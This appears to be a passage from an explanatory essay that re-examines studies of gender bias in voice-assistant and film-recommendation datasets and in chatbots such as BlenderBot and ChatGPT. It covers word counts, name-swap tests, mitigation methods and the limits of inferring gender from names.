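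The words most likely come from the list that Zhao and colleagues made with the help of WordNet. Their *gn glove* page on GitHub points to a folder of seed words called "wordlist", and the released files are in a folder called "word_list". But the copy on Hugging Face pairs "bloke" with "wench", one of the two words that Dinan and colleagues had said were missing from their lists for LIGHT. Either the list changed or they had overlooked the entry.

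The same copy has a few other odd entries, such as "effeminate", which counts as feminine although people mostly use it to describe men. But these words are rare in ordinary conversation, and the results below depend much more on a few common ones.

### Pronouns and marked words

Seaborn and colleagues counted pronouns with a separate list of 49. They also used a second dictionary of marked words, the Gendered Words Dataset, which three volunteers had compiled from WordNet's words for people. Most of its 6,244 entries are neutral. The percentages here, like per cent male bias, are masculine matches as a share of masculine and feminine matches combined.

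| | MASSIVE, masculine | MASSIVE, feminine | Per cent masculine | ReDial, masculine | ReDial, feminine | Per cent masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 71 | 50 | 58.7 | 3,501 | 1,411 | 71.3 |
| Marked words, Dinan list | 185 | 243 | 43.2 | 6,691 | 3,154 | 68.0 |
| Marked words, second dictionary | 252 | 195 | 56.4 | 6,122 | 2,840 | 68.3 |
| Names without agent names | 3,328 | 3,554 | 48.4 | 49,909 | 15,528 | 76.3 |

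These percentages differ from those in the paper because Seaborn and colleagues often left one group out of the total before dividing. Their ratios for pronouns in MASSIVE are 0.388 masculine, 0.273 feminine and 0.612 neutral, which add up to 1.27.

Neutral pronouns were more common than masculine or feminine ones in both corpora, with 112 in MASSIVE and 6,426 in ReDial. These figures overstate how often people were referred to neutrally, because an automatic count doesn't separate "they" for people from "they" for things, as when a user asks the assistant to check some new emails and "tell me what are they". The few apparent neopronouns (newer pronouns such as "ze") were often typing errors or "em" for "them".

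The Dinan list produced a feminine majority in MASSIVE, and Seaborn and colleagues used a chi-square test to decide whether it was larger than chance would produce. When the test assumes equal numbers of masculine matches (m) and feminine matches (f), it comes down to

χ² = (m − f)² / (m + f)

For MASSIVE this is (185 − 243)² / 428 = 7.86. If every gendered word were an independent toss of a fair coin, a value above 3.84 would occur one time in twenty, and a value of 7.86 or more about one time in two hundred.

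Gendered words aren't independent, though. A worker who has a mother in mind may mention her in several commands, and different workers answered the same prompts. In the printed examples, a request about tonight's hockey games and another about the all-time top goal scorers have the same worker number. If the marked words came in pairs of the same gender, there would be half as many independent observations, and chi-square would fall to 3.93, barely above the usual threshold.

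The word "mom" accounts for the whole feminine surplus. It occurs 63 times, apparently because people who try out an assistant think of calling their mothers more often than their fathers. Without it, there are 185 masculine words and 180 feminine ones, and chi-square is 0.07. The next most common matches are "wife" and "mother" (15 each), "lady" (13), "sister" and "dad" (12 each), "king" (10), "papa" (9) and "girlfriend" (8).

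The second dictionary reversed the result. In the text, Seaborn and colleagues report 256 masculine and 209 feminine words for MASSIVE (their table has 252 and 195), with a chi-square of 4.75. The dictionary's most common matches include "wife", "mother", "sister" and "dad", with the same counts as before, but not "mom". With 63 uses, "mom" would have been the most common match, so the dictionary seems to lack the word. Adding it would raise the feminine total to 272, again higher than the masculine total.

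Other matches are plainly mistakes. The second dictionary's most frequent hit in MASSIVE was "amazon" (33), surely the company, followed by "tom" (32), which Seaborn and colleagues take to be a contact or a celebrity. "Dog" appears 25 times, presumably because WordNet includes its slang use for a man. If "tom" and "dog" counted as masculine and "amazon" as feminine, removing all three would leave 199 masculine words and 176 feminine ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. MASSIVE seems to have roughly equal numbers of masculine and feminine words, with the larger group depending on the word list.

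Bartl and Leavy's dictionary method would probably have caught "mom", whose definition is normally just "mother", but it would not have helped with "amazon".

Seaborn and colleagues read the feminine majority differently. They think "mom" and "wife" reflect a society in which mothers do most of the caring and the standard household is a straight couple, so the surplus of feminine words may itself be a subtle form of masculine bias. Mothers may well appear in the data for that reason. But if a surplus of either masculine or feminine words is evidence of masculine bias, counting words can't show whether the data has that bias. Someone would have to read the commands to see whether users ask mothers for different things than fathers.

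### The masculine majority in ReDial

In ReDial, 68 per cent of gendered words are masculine by either dictionary. The Dinan list gives about 49 masculine and 23 feminine words per 10,000. The feminine rate is close to MASSIVE's 21, but the masculine rate is three times MASSIVE's 16. The count is too large for clustering to plausibly explain the gap.

The masculine words may not all refer to men. Apart from pronouns, the most common were "actor" (444), "man" (365), "actors" (305), "guy" (300), "hero" (197), "husband" (191) and "king" (163). The most common feminine words were "girl" (229) and "daughter" (207). Seaborn and colleagues note that speakers also use "guy", "actor" and "hero" for women, and that "king" was mostly part of the name of a restaurant, a place or a person. They still see the neutral uses as expressing the masculine default.

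Their mention of setting pronouns aside suggests that the total of 6,691 includes pronouns, and the counts also support this. The seven masculine nouns above add up to 1,965. If the total excluded pronouns, the other 4,726 matches would have to come from words that occur at most 163 times each, which would require at least 29 more masculine words nearly as common as "king".

If the marked words include all the pronouns in the table, subtracting the pronouns leaves 3,190 masculine and 1,743 feminine words, or 65 per cent masculine. "Actor", "actors", "guy", "hero" and "king" account for 1,409 of the masculine words. Without those five, the counts are almost equal, at 1,781 masculine and 1,743 feminine. This test is deliberately one-sided, because many of the actors and heroes really were men and it removes no doubtful feminine words. But it shows that most of the masculine surplus consists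 of pronouns and these five words, which have more than one use.

The pronoun counts are the most reliable part of the result, because "he" in a conversation about films usually refers to a particular actor, director or character. Workers wrote masculine pronouns two and a half times as often as feminine ones. That could reflect the workers' interests or the films themselves, in which men may have had more of the leading parts. The word counts can't separate these explanations, but a researcher could do so by looking up the cast of each film, because the data includes the film numbers.

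### Removing the assistants' names

Counting names fills a gap left by the word list, which misses the man in "Email Tom" just as it missed "Abigail" in LIGHT.

In assistant data, however, the most frequent name may be the assistant's own. Alexa is also a girl's name, so every command that begins with it would have added to the feminine total if Seaborn and colleagues had not excluded agent names. The feminine lead in MASSIVE is only 226 names, and a reader can't tell how large it would have been without the exclusion because they do not report how often Alexa, Siri and Olly occurred.

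They also labelled the ReDial results "names without agent names", although the ReDial workers were talking to each other and had little reason to say "Siri". The exclusion applied only to the name list, and "Amazon", the name of Alexa's maker, stayed in the count of marked words.

A name counted as masculine or feminine if it appeared in the records for only one sex, and as neutral if at least one man and one woman had it, as with Jaime, Riley and Taylor. Neutral names made up more than a quarter of the matches in both corpora, with 2,618 in MASSIVE and 24,748 in ReDial.

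The rule is more likely to make a common name neutral by mistake than a rare one. Suppose one application in 5,000 has the wrong sex. A name given to 25,000 boys in a year would then appear about five times among the girls, enough to put it on the girls' list and make it neutral. A name given to only ten boys would almost never be affected. The names that most clearly belong to men or women could therefore end up as neutral, while a name that only five families chose in one year keeps its gender. Seaborn and colleagues don't list the most common names in each group, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

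The files give the number of babies with each name, which would allow a better rule. Dinan and colleagues used baby-name counts to calculate the probability that a name was masculine or feminine when they labelled film characters in the OpenSubtitles data. With that method, a few stray records would hardly affect how John or Mary is labelled.

### The swapped figures for ReDial

The overall row for names in ReDial lists 49,909 masculine, 24,748 feminine and 15,528 neutral names, but the last two figures are swapped. The same table lists 13,846 feminine names in the training set and 1,682 in the test set, which add up to 15,528. Seaborn and colleagues also give 15,528 as the number of feminine names in the text, and their chi-square value of 18,064 is correct only for that figure.

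The neutral names in the two parts should then add up to 24,748, but they add up to 24,448. This looks like another misprint. The test row lists 2,205 neutral names, while the ratios beside it are correct only if the number is 2,505, which would account for the missing 300.

The mistake changes the result a good deal. The paper's ratio for masculine names, 0.669, is 49,909 divided by the sum of 49,909 and 24,748. This compares masculine names with neutral names, but anyone who takes the columns at face value will read it as the masculine share of gendered names, which is 76.3 per cent.

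The masculine and feminine totals are also reversed in two other overall rows, for one of the dictionaries in the first part of the study, so figures were probably miscopied into the tables more than once. The preprint record for Seaborn and colleagues, dated April 2023, shows no later revision. The text is the safer source wherever it disagrees with a table.

### How many of the names are names?

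The name count is unreliable even with the columns corrected. Seaborn and colleagues point out that "Great" is on the list as a masculine name, and that it occurs 14,330 times in ReDial. People recommending films to each other often say "great", here more than once per dialogue on average. The word makes up 29 per cent of the masculine name matches, and without it the masculine share falls from 76.3 to 69.6 per cent. "Awesome", which the list classes as neutral, adds another 1,604 matches.

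Some feminine names are also ordinary words. In the first part of the study, "hope" appeared 3,028 times in ReDial, where people often say they hope their partner will enjoy a film. If the name list includes Hope as a girl's name, the word could supply up to a fifth of the feminine total. Removing both "hope" and "great" would bring the masculine share back up to 74 per cent. Each of these words can therefore move the result by several points, in opposite directions, and nobody has checked the rest of the list.

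In MASSIVE, "great" occurs only 19 times, but the total number of name matches is just as hard to believe. Masculine, feminine and neutral names account for 9,500 matches, or one word in twelve. A million requests in 51 languages is about 20,000 per language, so this would mean nearly one name for every two requests. Commands about alarms, sums and the weather don't mention people nearly that often. The matches involve 843 different names, about one in seven of the distinct words in the corpus.

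Some of these must be ordinary words, and "will" and "may" are likely examples. Seaborn and colleagues say they removed very common words such as "and" and "the" before most counts, which may have removed "will", though their comments about pronouns among the marked words leave some doubt about whether they always did this. "May" is more likely to have remained. People often ask assistants about dates, and April, May and June are all girls' names. Feminine names lead by only 226 out of 6,882 gendered names, so a few hundred mentions of months would be enough to create that lead or to hide a masculine one.

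Capital letters would help to distinguish the name May from the verb "may", though not from the month. MASSIVE's text is all in lower case, however. ReDial has capitals, but ordinary words also take them at the start of a sentence, as when a worker answers "Great!" The Social Security Administration leaves the entry "Baby" in its data, so the word would also be counted as a name wherever users mention a real baby.

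Checking 200 random matches from each corpus to see which refer to a person would settle much of this. If only a third did, the published totals would be about three times too high. The sample would also give a rough masculine share for the real names. Until someone does this, the name results for both corpora are best left out of any comparison. The 76 per cent figure for ReDial is not a usable estimate, though the data may well contain more men's names than women's, as the pronouns suggest.

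### Dictionaries in a new setting

Seaborn and colleagues had already run into this problem in the first part of their study, where they looked for implicitly gendered language, meaning words that have no gender in their meaning but that people associate with men or women. They used two dictionaries. Roberts and Utych created one by asking 175 crowdworkers to rate words on a seven-point scale. The crowdworkers rated "tough" as masculine and "cute" as feminine. Gaucher and colleagues compiled the other by hand in 2011 for a study of job advertisements, and listed "confident" as masculine and "sensitive" as feminine.

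The two lists gave different results for MASSIVE. The first matched 93 masculine and 79 feminine words, and the second matched 13 and 74. In ReDial, both matched far more feminine words than masculine ones. Seaborn and colleagues found the explanation in how the dialogues used the words. "Love", the most common match, usually expressed a preference, as in "I do love scary movies". "Kind" was nearly always a noun, as in "what kind of music?", but a list written for job advertisements had counted it as a feminine trait 3,801 times. In MASSIVE, "warm" referred to the weather and "power" to electricity.

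A few words can dominate such a count. In ReDial, "love", "hope" and "kind" account for 13,291 of the 14,910 feminine matches, or 89 per cent.

To deal with this, Seaborn and colleagues made a dictionary of ambiguous terms called AVA (Ambiguity for Virtual Assistants). The first author read through the corpora and listed 185 candidates, and all three authors then rated them and discussed any disagreements. They kept words that had a special meaning in this kind of data, or at least one use that seemed gendered and at least one that didn't. This left 44 words, 26 masculine and 18 feminine, each with examples from the data. They report almost perfect agreement between the raters, but if they calculated it after the discussions, it only shows that the discussions ended in agreement.

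They then repeated the count without those 44 words.

| | MASSIVE, masculine | MASSIVE, feminine | ReDial, masculine | ReDial, feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dictionaries | 106 | 152 | 1,787 | 14,910 |
| Without the 44 ambiguous words | 54 | 12 | 1,344 | 1,128 |

The masculine share rose from 41 to 82 per cent in MASSIVE and from 11 to 54 per cent in ReDial. Seaborn and colleagues conclude that a masculine bias remains after the ambiguous words are removed. They preregistered their analysis plan but added this step after seeing the first results, in which they say they had no confidence.

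The masculine majority in MASSIVE depends heavily on two words, "dog" and "active". Of the 54 remaining masculine words, 25 are "dog". The dictionary lists "dog" as masculine because the raters associated dogs with men, but someone who asks an assistant about a dog is presumably talking about a pet. Another seven are "active", which on an assistant could easily describe an alarm. Without these two words, 22 masculine and 12 feminine ones are left, and chi-square drops from 26.73 to 2.94, below the usual threshold for significance. Half of the mentions of "cat" were a person's name. Seaborn and colleagues asked why there were so few cats compared with dogs, given how many Americans own a cat, and they suggest a link with the masculine associations of dogs.

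The ReDial result has a different weakness. Its most common masculine words after the removal are "man" (365) and "guy" (300), and "woman" (141) is among the most common feminine ones. These words are gendered by definition, so they belong in the count of marked words and aren't evidence about implicit language. Without them, ReDial has 679 masculine words and 987 feminine ones, and "cute" (553) is by far the most common. The film conversations therefore still lean feminine on the words the first part of the study was meant to examine.

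Removing an ambiguous word altogether also discards its relevant uses. Some people in ReDial used "power" to describe a character, and AVA removes those uses along with those about electricity. The method also skews the comparison towards whichever gender has fewer common words with a second meaning. In MASSIVE, it eliminated 92 per cent of the feminine matches but only half of the masculine ones. Reading a sample of the uses of each common word and scaling its count accordingly would preserve the relevant uses. Seaborn and colleagues don't necessarily recommend AVA for deleting words, and suggest that developers could also use it to find or even add ambiguous language.

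AVA covers only the two dictionaries of implicit language. Although Seaborn and colleagues had noticed "king" and "great", they made no similar list for the marked words and names, and they included those counts in the results unfiltered.

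## Using names to test how a chatbot treats people

The program that Seaborn and colleagues used counted "great" as a man's name because it couldn't distinguish names from ordinary words. Researchers testing a chatbot can avoid this problem by supplying the name themselves. In a name-swap test, they run the same conversation with different names, such as Ashley and Brian, and compare the chatbot's replies. They need to repeat the test many times because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. If the replies still differ on average, the name must be the cause, because nothing else has changed. Other tests swap gendered words such as "he" and "she" in the same way.

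### Two copies of a chatbot in conversation

Smith and Williams had BlenderBot talk to a copy of itself and gave each copy a randomly chosen persona. The first copy opened with "Hi! My name is" and a name from a list, and the two took turns until each had spoken six times. The researchers generated about a million of these conversations and compared the words that followed different names.

For gender, Smith and Williams used 383 names from a 2018 study by Newman and colleagues. For gender and ethnicity together, they combined 732 names from four earlier studies. One of these studies used mortgage applications in which people had stated their own ethnicity. Smith and Williams sorted its names into men's and women's by the sex most often recorded for each name in Social Security applications since 1920. The combined names formed eight lists of between 54 and 132 names, for men and women in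 four groups: Asian American and Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic and white.

The largest BlenderBot used words such as "mom", "waitress", "mall" and "fashion" more often after women's names, and "salesman", "finance", "poker" and "engineering" more often after men's. It mentioned most occupations more often after men's names, including plumbers and electricians, but mentioned receptionists and nutritionists more often after women's.

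The lists of unevenly used words also include names, such as "Danielle", "Sarah" and "Josh", so part of the difference comes from repeating the name. This makes the classifier's scores harder to interpret. It scored 0.15 percentage points above chance for names that belong to one gender less than 75 per cent of the time, and 1.53 points above chance for names that do so more than 99 per cent of the time. The increase could have arisen because BlenderBot had learned which names are women's and adjusted its conversation, or because it repeated names, since the classifier can guess a gender more easily from "Martha" than from "Alex".

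The results for ethnicity are easier to interpret, because they concern what the second copy said about the name. It often replied with comments like "That's a pretty name". When its first reply contained "real name", the name was associated with Black people 96 per cent of the time. When the reply contained "interesting name", 64 per cent of the names were associated with Asian American and Pacific Islander people, 35 per cent with Black people and zero per cent with white people. People who hear such remarks from everyone they meet may well find them tiresome or insulting.

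One of these differences was that White-associated names accounted for 92 per cent of the replies containing "that name", mainly because BlenderBot gave an odd reply, all in capitals, to anyone called Martha. As with "mom" in the voice-assistant data, removing one item may eliminate a gap between groups, so researchers should check results name by name.

### Larger and smaller chatbots

Smith and Williams conclude that larger chatbots tend to be more biased. They compared three sizes of BlenderBot with DialoGPT, another chatbot trained on Reddit. The last column shows how closely the mix of men's and women's names in conversations about each occupation matched the mix of men and women in that occupation in the United States. A perfect match would score 1.

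| Chatbot | Parameters | Classifier score | Match with occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 2.7 billion | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| BlenderBot | 400 million | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| BlenderBot | 90 million | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| DialoGPT | 345 million | 0.57 | 0.23 |

The largest chatbot clearly has the highest scores, but the classifier score does not rise steadily with size. The 400-million-parameter version scored lower than the 90-million-parameter one. These two also differ in training, because Smith and Williams trained the 400-million version to imitate the largest one, while the 90-million version was an existing model.

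The match with occupations rises steadily, but partly because Smith and Williams entered a value of 50 per cent women when a smaller chatbot never mentioned an occupation. A chatbot that talks about few jobs therefore tends to have a correlation near zero, even if it stereotypes the jobs it does mention.

They also measured how often each chatbot assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. On StereoSet, the largest version did so 13.8 percentage points more often than chance. The figure was 9.4 points for both a 1.4-billion-parameter version and the 90-million-parameter version, and 7.7 for the 400-million-parameter version. So there is good evidence that the largest BlenderBot was the most biased of these chatbots, but only weak evidence that bias generally grows with size.

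### Weakening the effect of a name

Smith and Williams tried three kinds of remedy on the largest BlenderBot, all of which involved further training on its own conversations.

The simplest method was name scrambling. A program replaced the name in each conversation with a random one, so a conversation about shopping malls might follow "Josh" as often as "Danielle". The second method used a form of control token. One version took its labels from the gender classifier, as described earlier. The other labelled a line as biased if its words were, on average, more than 0.8 per cent more common in conversations with that gender of name than in all conversations. The researchers then asked the chatbot for unbiased lines. The third method was unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty when the chatbot favours words typical of one gender's conversations. The penalty can apply to one word at a time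 or to whole replies the chatbot has generated.

The table compares them on three measures. The word gap is a single number that combines the differences in how often words appear after men's and women's names. For the last column, the first copy introduced itself with a phrase such as "I am a petite woman" instead of a name.

| Training | Classifier score, names | Word gap, names | Classifier score, gendered nouns |
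|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 1.40 | 0.098 | 2.92 |
| Own conversations, no remedy | 1.10 | 0.103 | 2.47 |
| Name scrambling | 0.15 | 0.035 | 2.32 |
| Labels from the classifier | 0.89 | 0.215 | 2.85 |
| Labels from word frequencies | 0.12 | 0.150 | 1.75 |
| Unlikelihood, single words | 1.10 | 0.108 | 1.99 |
| Unlikelihood, whole replies | 0.34 | 0.074 | 1.26 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because that chatbot had the same kind of extra training as the chatbots with remedies and chose its words in the same way. Name scrambling nearly eliminated the reaction to names but hardly changed the reaction to the nouns "woman" and "man", which makes sense because scrambling teaches a chatbot to ignore only names. Penalising whole replies was less effective for names but roughly halved the score for nouns.

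Like the classifier's labels, labels based on word frequencies lowered the score for names but widened the word gap, this time by almost half. A low classifier score is therefore not enough to show that conversations with men and women have become alike. Smith and Williams suggest that labels work less directly than the other two methods because the chatbot has to learn for itself what makes a line biased.

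They also asked crowdworkers to compare three of the new chatbots with the original. The workers slightly preferred talking to the one with word-frequency labels (56 per cent chose it over the original). They judged the one with penalties on whole replies slightly less human than the original, choosing it as the more human 44 per cent of the time. Name scrambling made no clear difference to either judgement.

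### Real requests under different names

People mostly ask modern assistants for help with tasks, so BlenderBot's conversations with itself are a poor guide to how people use them. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, applied the name-swap method to real requests from ChatGPT users. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the user, as opposed to someone the user asks about, such as a job applicant.

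ChatGPT can learn a user's name through Memory, which keeps facts from earlier chats, or Custom Instructions, where users can describe themselves. The researchers took 1.1 million first messages from paying users and generated new replies as if the sender had a different name. To compare genders, they used the 15 most common names for women and for men among Americans born from 1960 to 2023. Each name was given to more than 500,000 babies, over 98 per cent of them of one sex. For each message, the researchers drew two women's names and two men's names, which gave four pairs of replies to compare.

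The researchers then used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to rate whether giving one reply in each pair to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which reply would go to whom. At first they included in the input who had received which reply, and GPT-4o labelled almost any difference as harmful, often even after they swapped the two users. They solved this by leaving out the users' genders.

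Since a chatbot's replies vary, some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. In one example, a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Suppose that a woman's name brings the education answer with probability p and a man's name with probability q, and that GPT-4o considers education for her and engineering for him a harmful stereotype. Then:

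stereotyped pairs = p(1 − q)

reversed pairs = q(1 − p)

net score = p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

If p and q are both 50 per cent, a quarter of pairs are stereotyped and a quarter reversed, so the net score is zero. If p is 60 per cent and q is 50 per cent, the net score is 10 per cent. Chance differences cancel out, so the score measures how much the name changes the reply.

On a random sample of chats, the net score was below 0.1 per cent of pairs for all six models tested. It varied by task and was highest for story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, scored above 2 per cent. The other five, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview, stayed below 1 per cent on every task. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate replies from GPT-4o mini for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and found no significant difference between the ratings for men's and women's names.

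The rates also depend on how the chatbot receives the name. With GPT-4o mini, they were about twice as high through Memory as through Custom Instructions. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's instructions state that a user's Custom Instructions are irrelevant to 99 per cent of requests, which may lead it to ignore the name. The paper gives the correlation between the Memory and Custom Instructions rates across tasks as 0.94 in one part and 0.97 in another.

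The researchers also tested four models before their final stage of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its replies. Stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common at that stage. Asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini before reinforcement learning gave a user named Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants, and gave a user named Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model answered 11 for both. The researchers note that a single example proves little, but stereotypes were more common before reinforcement learning in all the tasks they chose for this comparison.

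### How well the AI rater agrees with people

All these rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement. To check it for gender, Eloundou and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 50 pairs of replies to publicly available messages. They ran similar checks for ethnicity, comparing each group with white-sounding names, and for two features of style.

| What the raters judged | Correlation with people | Same direction as people (%) |
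|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3 |
| Asian stereotypes | 0.75 | 68.0 |
| Black stereotypes | 0.67 | 74.0 |
| Hispanic stereotypes | 0.34 | 41.8 |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0 |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76.0 |

Agreement was high for gender but much lower for Hispanic stereotypes, so the reported rates for ethnicity are less reliable. Using a different company's model as the rater would not have helped much with gender, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.85 and a large Llama model scored 0.84.

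Even the result for gender needs some care. The researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the full range of ratings, from clear stereotypes to clear reversals, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Nearly all ordinary pairs are close to zero. The check shows that GPT-4o recognises clear cases much as people do, but not whether 0.1 per cent is the right rate. If GPT-4o wrongly flags pairs at random, the errors cancel in the net score, but if it misses half of the real stereotypes, the score will be half as large as it should be.

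The low agreement on style also affects the part of the study that used GPT-4o to look for any consistent difference, harmful or not. GPT-4o rated the language in replies to women as simpler, with a score of 52.1 per cent, where 50 means no difference. People's judgments of which reply was simpler often differed from GPT-4o's, so Eloundou and colleagues treat such findings as a demonstration of the method.

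### The test in system cards

OpenAI has since included a version of this test in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the user begins with "Hi, I'm" and a name, the model greets the user by name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". The test uses more than 600 requests, chosen because GPT-4o mini's replies to them had shown a lot of bias. GPT-4o still rates the replies. Because the requests are about ten times harder than ordinary ones, OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use.

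GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, or slightly better. In the next system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was level with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI used the same requests and rater for the GPT-5.6 models.

A fixed set of requests makes it easy to compare models, but this set was selected for the failures of an older model, GPT-4o mini. Almost any other model would probably do better on it, and a new model may have trouble with different requests. Dividing by ten has a similar problem, because the gap between hard and ordinary requests may not be tenfold for every model. A fresh sample of ordinary chats, like the one from 2024, would give a more reliable estimate of how often users encounter stereotypes.

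### What a name reveals about a person

Both research teams used records about real people to sort names into men's and women's. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that researchers rely far too readily on links between names and gender.

Most people are named as babies, so a name reflects what the parents knew and wanted at the time, and the child may grow up to have a different gender. Some people change their names when they transition, but the new name may not indicate a gender. In one survey cited by Gautam and colleagues, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names had picked a neutral one. A program that sorts names into male and female will be wrong about nearly all non-binary people.

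The association between a name and a gender also varies with time and place. Americans have increasingly given some formerly unisex names to girls, and neutral names are becoming more popular in the United States and Israel. Andrea and Nicola are usually men's names in Italy and women's names in Germany. Many Chinese names lose any link with gender when written in the Roman alphabet.

These problems lead to large errors. Gautam and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Lockhart and colleagues, which compared several programs' guesses with what nearly 20,000 authors of social science articles said about themselves. Depending on the program, 4.6 to 86 per cent of guesses about gender or ethnicity were wrong. Programs guessed ethnicity wrongly 55 to 75 per cent of the time for Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern and North African people, compared with less than 10 per cent for white, Chinese and Korean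 people. Most of the people in the study live in the United States, so the error rates can't simply be applied to, say, a product with users in India.

Researchers can drop the names that don't clearly belong to one gender, but that changes whom they study. Eloundou and colleagues' 98 per cent rule excludes everyone called Alex, and their choice of the most common names excludes everyone with a rare one. In a century of Israeli records, names with 100 or fewer bearers made up 97 per cent of all names but covered only 9 per cent of the population.

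A name can suggest ethnicity, religion, age or class as well as gender. In Germany, for example, people associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. If a chatbot treats Kevin and Charlotte differently, a researcher who has recorded only their genders may attribute the whole difference to gender.

### When the user's real gender doesn't matter

A name-swap test can avoid much of this criticism because it measures how a chatbot reacts to a name such as "Ashley", which doesn't require knowing any real person's gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly tested employers' reactions to names in a well-known 2004 experiment that Eloundou and colleagues cite. They sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg had a 50 per cent higher callback rate than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

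Gautam and colleagues consider it acceptable to study which ideas a model associates with a name. They consider it only "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from invented people, because this still reinforces the belief that names show gender. They reject only conclusions about real people based on names alone. By this standard, it is wrong to count the women among a journal's authors by their first names, but not to test how BlenderBot reacts to "Danielle".

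The defence is weaker when researchers say that gender caused the reaction. Eloundou and colleagues used women's names such as Ashley, Jessica and Amanda, which were especially popular in the 1980s and 1990s, and men's names such as John, James and Robert, which have been common for much longer. The women's names therefore probably suggest younger people on average, so if ChatGPT does use simpler language for them, age could be part of the reason. The Social Security files list names by year of birth, so researchers could choose men's and women's names with similar age profiles.

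Gender scores are also hard to compare across ethnic groups. Smith and Williams found a gender score of 1.64 for white-associated names and 0.37 for names associated with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Eloundou and colleagues also found the most gender stereotyping with white-sounding names and the least with Asian-sounding ones. But a chatbot trained mainly on English text may not recognize Linh as usually a woman's name and Duc as usually a man's. It might stereotype the same users if their gender were clear in another way, so these results don't show that chatbots treat Asian men and women more equally.

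The tests alone also cannot measure how differently a chatbot treats real women and men. In 2024 ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15 per cent of chats. If names changed fewer than one reply in a thousand in those chats, they would change fewer than one in 6,000 replies overall. But users also reveal their gender through their topics and writing style, and a name swap deliberately keeps these the same. The total difference in treatment could therefore be much larger than the effect of names.

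Sometimes the user's gender determines whether a reply is right. Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT used "she" somewhat more often for women's names when writing recommendation letters, and they note that users may be writing about themselves. Calling Ashley "she" in such a letter will usually be correct. But even if 98 per cent of babies named Ashley were girls, thousands would still be boys, and the chatbot would be wrong about those who grew up as men. To score these replies for accuracy, a researcher would have to ask users their gender.

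A test can also have the user state a gender. In a smaller experiment, Eloundou and colleagues gave ChatGPT profiles such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada" and "I'm non-binary. I live in Canada", and compared the replies with those to a user who mentioned only Canada. They found no significant bias for the non-binary profile. The scores for the woman's profile were lower than those for women's names, whereas BlenderBot had reacted more strongly to "woman" than to a name. However, the name test compared women with men, while the profile test compared a woman with someone of unstated gender, and that difference may be smaller however the chatbot responds to names.

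## Whether a skewed word count shows gender bias

A count of gendered words has no built-in standard for what an unbiased result would be, unlike a name-swap test, in which the replies should be alike on average if only the name differs. To conclude that LIGHT is biased because 73 per cent of its gendered words are male, a reader has to assume that the share should be lower, that it reflects how the text treats women, and that somebody is worse off as a result. The conclusion also depends on a word list that may miss words and covers only men and women.

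### An even split as the target

In the LIGHT paper, Dinan and colleagues aim for a chatbot that uses equal numbers of male and female words. They justify this target by arguing that LIGHT is fiction, so its writers can use creative licence to build a world with "gender parity". This is a good argument for LIGHT, but not for text about real people.

An even split between male and female words is a natural expectation for ConvAI2, where strangers chat about their lives and families, but a strange one for Wikipedia biographies if about 81 per cent of them are about men, as the classifier's scores imply. Without new biographies, equal counts would require each page about a woman to have roughly four times as many gendered words as each page about a man. Adding missing biographies of women would be a better remedy, but a word count can't show how many are missing, because that depends on history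 and on Wikipedia's editors.

General collections of English text also skew male. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, counted male and female keywords in two collections for training language models. In the BabyLM corpus, which includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, male keywords made up 2.07 per cent of the text and female ones 1.03 per cent, a male share of 67 per cent. In a larger collection of books and Wikipedia articles, the male share was 58 per cent. Trhlik and colleagues used a different word list from Dinan and colleagues, so these figures can't be ranked against LIGHT's 73 per cent, but they suggest that a male share well above 50 per cent is common. That doesn't make the skew acceptable if the aim is to change what chatbots learn.

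Even where 50 per cent is the right target, it applies only to a collection as a whole, not to each reply. In LIGHT's test set, about 39 per cent of the human replies contain a gendered word, and only 12 per cent of those contain both male and female ones. People usually talk about one person at a time, so a chatbot that balanced male and female words in every reply would sound odd.

A researcher can avoid much of this trouble by deciding, before counting, what to compare the word count with. This could be the cast lists for conversations about films, or human replies to the same conversations for a chatbot. The designers of a new game can decide how many women they want in it. The count then measures how far the data is from the chosen standard, and whoever chose that standard has to defend it.

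### Numbers and roles

Dinan and colleagues write in the LIGHT paper that balancing references to men and women is not enough, because writers may still describe the female characters in sexist ways. They give the example of a stereotyped line spoken by a queen: "I spend my days doing embroidery and having a talk with the ladies". Because "ladies" counts as a female word, every line like this brings the female share of gendered words closer to 50 per cent.

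A chatbot can also score well by hardly mentioning women. Dinan and colleagues list the 20 most common words in their combined model's replies, leaving out words such as "the". When the labels match the human replies, the list includes "queen", "king" and "sir". When the label is fixed at F0M0 (no gendered words), none of the three is on the list. Avoiding gendered words may be sensible for an assistant that knows nothing about its user, but the game's fault was too few women, and this approach removes words for women as well as words for men.

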